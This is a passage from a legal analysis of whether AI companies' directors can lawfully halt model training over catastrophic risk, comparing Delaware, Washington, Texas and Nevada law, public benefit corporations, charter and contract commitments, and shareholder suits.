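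A halt that the law requires is therefore easier to defend than a voluntary one, because the directors do not need a business case for it. The board that estimated a 2% chance of disaster would not need to make the calculation that troubled it.

The law will not always be clear. A director who honestly believes that the company is acting lawfully does not act in bad faith, even if she turns out to be wrong. The same should be true of a director who halts the work because counsel honestly but mistakenly advises that it is illegal. A board that wanted this protection would need real legal advice before it decided.

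In 2011 Strine refused to block Massey's sale to a competitor, Alpha Natural Resources. Six years later, in *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*, the Court of Chancery found the shareholders' allegations detailed enough to support an oversight claim but dismissed it because the merger had ended their right to sue on Massey's behalf. An AI company badly weakened by a disaster might also be sold, and its shareholders could lose their claim in the same way.

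### The suits of 2026

Shareholders have already sued directors over how their companies develop AI. According to The D&O Diary, a Microsoft shareholder filed a derivative suit against 14 directors and officers on June 30, 2026, in federal court in the Western District of Washington. The complaint accuses them of letting Microsoft violate copyright law in building its AI products and of concealing this from investors. It also alleges that they hid problems with Copilot, the company's AI assistant, including its branding and capacity. The claims include breach of fiduciary duty and a violation of section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, which covers what companies tell shareholders when asking for their votes. An Adobe shareholder filed a similar suit against that company's board in April.

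A shareholder has brought a derivative suit against Alphabet's directors in federal court in California. According to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, the shareholder alleges that the directors ignored signs that the company was misleading the public and unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voiceprints. The shareholder blames them for a costly wave of copyright and biometric privacy lawsuits.

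The allegations in both articles are untested, because they come from complaints, not rulings. They concern copyright, privacy and disclosure, not catastrophic risk. That focus makes sense after *Citigroup*, because a plaintiff who alleges that directors tolerated illegal training does not have to persuade a judge to second-guess a business risk. The companies are also already paying lawyers to defend the underlying cases, whereas nobody can sue over a catastrophe that has not happened.

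Even a victory for these shareholders would do little to force the kind of halt safety advocates want. If a court found that a company had trained its models on pirated books, the company could buy licenses and train an equally powerful model on the same books.

### Which suit should directors fear more?

The business judgment rule gives strong protection to a board that studies the evidence and decides honestly, whether it halts the program or continues after a warning. Zurn quoted an earlier ruling that directors who respond to a red flag get the usual presumption of loyalty, good faith and care. A shareholder could not normally win by persuading a judge that a 10% risk of disaster was too high.

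The two suits differ more when directors have not informed themselves. The charter clause will probably protect them from damages if they halt after one careless meeting, but it will not protect them if they continue because they have deliberately avoided hearing about safety. A board that declined to ask for a risk estimate in order to keep a low figure off the record could therefore lose more protection than it gained.

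Directors may still face more practical pressure to continue than to halt. A halt can cut the share price within a day, and some shareholder will probably be ready to sue over the drop, while the harm from continuing may take years to appear or never appear. Shareholders can bring an oversight claim only once the company has suffered some loss, and a disaster large enough to justify halting might bankrupt the company and leave the claim to a trustee. Fear of an oversight suit is a good reason for a board to create a safety committee, schedule its reports and question the people who write them, but a much weaker reason to stop training.

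## Would the answer change for Microsoft, in another state or under another charter?

Washington law would probably protect Microsoft's directors about as much as Delaware law would protect Alphabet's and Meta's, although Microsoft's directors would have fewer precedents to cite. Nevada law would protect a halt more strongly. A charter that requires directors to weigh the public's interests along with the shareholders' would change the answer most.

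Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes among a company, its directors and its shareholders, even when a shareholder sues in another state. Without this rule, directors could owe different duties in every state where a shareholder sued. In 2008 a Washington appeals court used Delaware law to judge the directors of Loudeye, a digital music company in Seattle, because Loudeye was a Delaware corporation.

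The doctrine covers only a company's internal affairs. California's AI safety statute, federal securities law and antitrust law apply wherever a company is incorporated.

### Microsoft and Washington law

Washington's statute on directors' duties, RCW 23B.08.300, requires a director to act in good faith, with the care of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position, and in a way the director reasonably believes to be in the corporation's best interests. A director who meets these requirements is not liable, even if the decision turns out badly.

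On paper, this standard is stricter than Delaware law, under which directors aren't liable for carelessness short of gross negligence and their honest beliefs need only be rational, not reasonable. A shareholder suing over a halt at Microsoft could therefore argue that two weeks of study was less than a prudent person would have wanted.

Washington's courts soften the statute with their own business judgment rule. In *Nursing Home Building Corp. v. DeHart* (1975), an appeals court held that the rule protects a decision within the company's power and management's authority if there is a reasonable basis to believe management acted in good faith. The state's Supreme Court applied the rule in *Spokane Concrete Products* (1995) but made an exception for fraud, dishonesty or incompetence, including a failure to use proper care, skill and diligence. That exception seems wider than Delaware's exception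 for gross negligence, though Washington has too few cases to show how much wider.

The difference would matter less in a suit for damages. Washington lets a company's articles of incorporation, the state's equivalent of a charter, free directors from damages except for intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law, unlawful distributions to shareholders, and personal benefits to which the director was not entitled. If Microsoft's articles contain such a clause, as those of most large companies do, its directors would not have to pay damages for halting the AI program carelessly.

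The Washington clause could protect directors whom Delaware's would not, because Washington has no separate exception for disloyalty or bad faith. Suppose Microsoft's directors wrote that they had set shareholders' interests aside for humanity. A plaintiff would have to show that this was intentional misconduct. He would have a decent argument, since the directors acted deliberately and knew their decision would hurt shareholders. The directors would reply that a deliberate choice is not misconduct just because the law turns out not to allow it. No Washington court seems to have settled the point.

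Washington follows Delaware closely on procedure. In the *F5 Networks* litigation (2009), the Washington Supreme Court adopted Delaware's test for when a demand on the board would be futile. Delaware has since revised the test, and Washington would presumably accept the revision. The shareholder who sued Microsoft's directors over copyright in June 2026 will probably face some version of the test.

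Washington law is least developed on whether directors may consider the interests of outsiders. The state has no general statute that lets directors of an ordinary corporation weigh the interests of employees or the public, and no leading case like *Revlon* or *eBay*. Microsoft's lawyers could point out that the statute on directors' duties refers to the best interests of the corporation and does not mention shareholders separately, and argue that the corporation is a lasting enterprise with interests of its own. But Washington judges often look to Delaware when they have no precedent. Laster's opinion that directors serve the shareholders of their own company would not bind them, but it might well persuade them.

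Microsoft's board would therefore be wise to record the same business reasons as a Delaware board would. But Microsoft has no controlling founder, so nobody has enough votes to keep the directors in office if shareholders try to replace them.

### Texas and Nevada

Texas and Nevada have been competing with Delaware for incorporations. According to *Is “DExit” real?* (Hoggatt, Litowitz and colleagues, 2026), Texas wrote the business judgment rule into its statutes in 2025 through Senate Bill 29. A plaintiff who sues the directors of a listed Texas company must rebut the presumption in their favor and also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers.

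A Texas company can also require shareholders to own a minimum stake, set as high as 3% of its stock, before they bring a derivative suit. At a company worth $2 trillion, a 3% minimum would be $60 billion of shares, which would rule out almost every pension fund. Shareholders generally cannot inspect emails unless the emails carry out an official corporate action. Under an older provision, the law on directors' duties does not prohibit them from promoting a social purpose, even if the company's charter includes no such purpose. That would help a board that stopped its AI program partly for the public's sake, though nobody has tested the provision's limits. The new Texas Business Court issued only 42 written opinions in its first year.

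Nevada goes further. Directors there must act in good faith and with a view to the corporation's interests, but they may consider employees, customers, the economy, the community and society. They do not have to give dominant weight to shareholders or any other group.

| State | When directors may owe damages | Interests of outsiders, in an ordinary corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Mainly disloyalty or bad faith, if the charter has the usual clause | Directors may consider them if shareholders also benefit |
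| Washington | Intentional misconduct, knowing lawbreaking, unlawful distributions or improper personal benefits, if the articles have the usual clause | No general statute and little case law |
| Texas (listed companies) | Fraud, intentional misconduct, knowing lawbreaking or acts beyond the company's powers | The statute does not prohibit action that promotes a social purpose |
| Nevada | Intentional misconduct, fraud or knowing lawbreaking | Directors may consider society and need not put shareholders first |

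The Nevada rule would help most in the hardest Delaware case, where directors halt the program for the public's sake and admit that the chance of disaster is 2%. They could argue that the statute allows them to consider society. In *Chur v. Eighth Judicial District Court* (2020), the Nevada Supreme Court held that gross negligence is not enough for personal liability and that a plaintiff must show that directors knew their conduct was wrongful. Directors who honestly thought the statute allowed their halt would be very hard to sue successfully. They would still need to explain how they acted with a view to the corporation's interests.

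The Nevada rules that protect directors who halt an AI program would also protect directors who keep training after reading alarming reports, so safety advocates should not conclude that Nevada law favors caution. An oversight claim against directors who kept training would be difficult even in Delaware.

### Would Meta or Alphabet leave Delaware?

Reuters' *Meta in talks to reincorporate in Texas or another state, exit Delaware* (2025), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that Meta had discussed a move with Texas officials. Meta does not seem to have moved. Its *Schedule 14C* (2026), an October notice to shareholders, describes a new charter adopted under Delaware law that takes effect in January 2027. Alphabet's ballot for its June 2026 meeting included no proposal to change its state of incorporation.

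Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas after the Delaware ruling against Musk's pay, and Dell's shareholders approved the same move with 97% of the vote, according to Revell (2026), *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas*. Hoggatt and colleagues report that by mid-2025 at least 18 companies had proposed leaving Delaware that year, but 11 had proposed moving there. About two-thirds of the Fortune 500 remained incorporated in Delaware.

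Reincorporating in another state requires approval from the board and the shareholders. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule to a decision to reincorporate in Nevada, even though Nevada law might be more favorable to directors and controlling shareholders. The court considered the benefit of facing fewer lawsuits in the future too speculative to create a conflict of interest.

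They might have seen it differently if the directors had been escaping a particular lawsuit. If Meta moved to Nevada in January for general reasons and halted its AI program two years later, Nevada law would govern the halt. If its directors had already decided on the halt and moved the company first to avoid liability for it, a plaintiff would argue that the move gave them a concrete benefit. Moving after the vote would probably not help them, because a court would normally judge the halt by the law that applied when the board voted.

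### Changing the company's purpose

A company can also stay in Delaware and change what its directors must pursue. Most charters allow any lawful business, but a purpose clause can be narrower. Laster (2023), in *New Enterprise Associates 14, L.P. v. Rich*, explained that such a clause directs the duty of loyalty toward the stated purpose. Directors must pursue that purpose for the benefit of the corporation and its shareholders, and may not replace it with one they prefer.

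If Alphabet's charter limited its AI work to systems that the board judged safe for the public, directors who stopped work because they judged the next model unsafe would be following the charter. A shareholder could hardly accuse them of substituting their own aims for the company's.

In *McRitchie*, Laster wrote that a charter could reorient directors' duties toward diversified shareholders. He did not decide whether an ordinary corporation's charter could reorient them toward humanity, which would be a bigger step because diversified shareholders are still shareholders. He had also written in *New Enterprise* that removing the core of the duty of loyalty would destroy the fiduciary relationship. A clause that limits the company to safe AI would probably hold up better in court than one that requires directors to put the world first.

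A listed company also could not get its shareholders to promise not to sue over a halt. *New Enterprise* concerned Fugue, a cloud security startup whose venture capital investors had agreed not to challenge a sale of the company that met eight criteria. Laster held that the promise was not invalid as a whole, because the investors were sophisticated and it covered one specific kind of transaction, but that it could not protect anyone who had intentionally harmed them. He wrote that a broad promise not to sue for breach of fiduciary duty would be "a non-starter", and that even a narrow one would probably be unreasonable if it bound retail investors.

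### Becoming a public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a form set out in sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's corporate statute. Such a company must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. When the legislature created the form in 2013, it required 90% of an existing company's shares to approve a conversion, and it cut this to two-thirds in 2015. Since 2020, converting has required only the ordinary vote for amending a charter, normally a majority of the voting power, after the board proposes the change.

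At Meta, Zuckerberg alone can supply that majority. On October 20, 2026, his entities, which held 56.1% of the votes, approved the new charter by written consent. Meta held no shareholder meeting and did not ask anyone else to vote. A committee of disinterested directors had recommended the change. If the board proposed turning Meta into a public benefit corporation, Zuckerberg could approve it the same way. At Alphabet, Page and Brin would have to agree with each other or win other shareholders' votes.

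Microsoft would use a different form, the social purpose corporation, which Washington has allowed since 2012. Directors of such a company may give weight to its stated social purpose. Conversion requires at least two-thirds of the votes, so Microsoft would need the support of many large investment funds.

Under section 365, directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance three things:

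- the shareholders' financial interests;
- the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit in the charter.

The statute protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. At the same 2% risk, a public benefit corporation's directors could record in the minutes that the public's expected loss of $1 trillion outweighs the shareholders' expected gain of $136 billion, and halt the program for that reason. Those minutes would show that the directors were doing their job, although in an ordinary Delaware corporation they could be evidence of bad faith.

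However, the directors could not ignore the shareholders. If they wrote that they had disregarded the financial loss altogether, a plaintiff could argue that they had not balanced anything. Even then, they would probably owe no damages. Under the usual charter clause, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise.

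Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and at a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People whom a dangerous model might hurt have no right to sue under these provisions. Being a public benefit corporation therefore makes it safer for directors to halt an AI program, but it doesn't let the public force them to.

According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, some scholars consider the public benefit corporation nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects most directors who take outsiders into account. The form would be more useful to a board that openly gives up profit, because the board would have a statute to rely on.

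The form can suit an AI company such as Anthropic, whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaying a dangerous model is therefore close to the core of its directors' job. A trust with the same purpose elects most of the board, although *Amoral Drift* doubts that the shareholders who can enforce the trust would ever sue its trustees for allowing an unsafe but profitable strategy.

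### Promising in advance to halt

A board that wants to commit itself before the pressure arrives could propose a charter clause that forbids training a more capable model until an independent evaluator has approved the safeguards. Delaware law allows a charter to limit the board's powers, so directors who stopped training under the clause would be obeying the charter.

The promise would last only while the clause stayed in the charter, and at Meta the board and Zuckerberg could repeal it with another written consent. The charter could require 80% of the votes for repeal. Zuckerberg, with 60.6%, would then need about half of the votes he does not hold. But the company would need the same 80% to correct the clause, and a limit that made sense in 2026 might block harmless research in 2028.

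A contract would be easier to adopt but is legally more complicated. One day before its shares began trading, the investment bank Moelis & Company agreed with its founder, Ken Moelis, that the board would get his written consent before taking eighteen kinds of action. Laster (2024), in *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, held that these requirements covered nearly everything a board does and so violated the rule that the board manages the company. The founder could have got most of what he wanted through the charter or special preferred stock.

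Laster distinguished such internal arrangements from commercial contracts. A company that agrees to buy all its parts from one supplier, or a borrower that agrees not to pay dividends, limits its freedom but does not hand over the management of its business.

Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to the corporate statute, which lets a company promise current or future shareholders that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with someone's approval. Then, in January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision because the pension fund had sued almost ten years after the bank signed the agreement. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, explain that delay can bar a challenge to an act only if the act is voidable rather than void from the start. The justices therefore asked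 whether the company could have achieved the same thing by any lawful means. They did not decide whether the provisions were valid or what the new section means, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026).

Under section 122(18), Alphabet could presumably promise a foundation that owns some of its stock not to train AI models beyond a stated level without the foundation's consent. The directors would still owe their usual duties when they signed, so they would need to believe that the agreement served Alphabet. Alphabet would also need to get something in return. The foundation could sue if Alphabet broke the promise, but it could also release the company from it.

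A commercial contract might be simpler. An insurer could cover AI accidents only while the company kept to certain safety limits, or a lender could demand early repayment if the company exceeded them. Directors who then stopped training could point to the cost of losing the insurance or the loan. Laster also treated this kind of restriction as ordinary business.

A board should be more careful about using a contract to bind its successors. In 1998 the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a takeover defense that would have prevented newly elected directors from removing a poison pill for six months. If Alphabet's directors signed a permanent promise not to train just as shareholders were about to replace them, a judge would probably be suspicious, even with section 122(18) in force.

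### Can a mission survive the people who profit from it?

A charter can permit directors to halt the AI program, but they may still face pressure not to. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way companies shed their social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a responsible company and raise its profits by running it less responsibly. Each small shareholder knows that his decision will not determine the outcome, so he feels little responsibility and sells. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate this and run the company less responsibly themselves.

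*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI companies designed their governance to restrain the wrong people. OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of ordinary investors, but paid employees and suppliers with stakes in future profits. These "superstakeholders" want growth as much as any investor does, and the companies cannot operate without them.

The main evidence is OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. The company's nonprofit board had no shareholders and no duty to maximize profit, so it was about as free as a board can be. But many employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered them jobs. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left. A few months later, employees sold stock at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

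The explanation is persuasive, but the chapter describes it as partly speculation. Employees may have been loyal to Altman or angry at a board that explained itself badly. And the dispute was about a chief executive, not a halt.

Alphabet and Meta would be less exposed to suppliers, since they own many of their data centers, but they also pay employees in stock. A halt would reduce the value of that stock and give ambitious researchers a reason to leave for a competitor, and a new charter would not stop them. The chapter suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and avoids accidents. It also acknowledges that somebody has to measure safety, and that a danger that appears in ten years will not affect a bonus the company pays in three.

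There is still a reasonable case for such structures. *Amoral Drift* cites research on companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe. These companies have been fairly profitable, and scholars credit them with resisting short-term pressure and keeping to their missions, particularly when the foundation's directors stay somewhat separate from the company's managers. Anthropic's recent decision to delay training also suggests that investors and well-paid employees do not always get their way. One delay is weak evidence, though, and Anthropic's directors have not yet had to choose between their mission and a permanent loss of the business.
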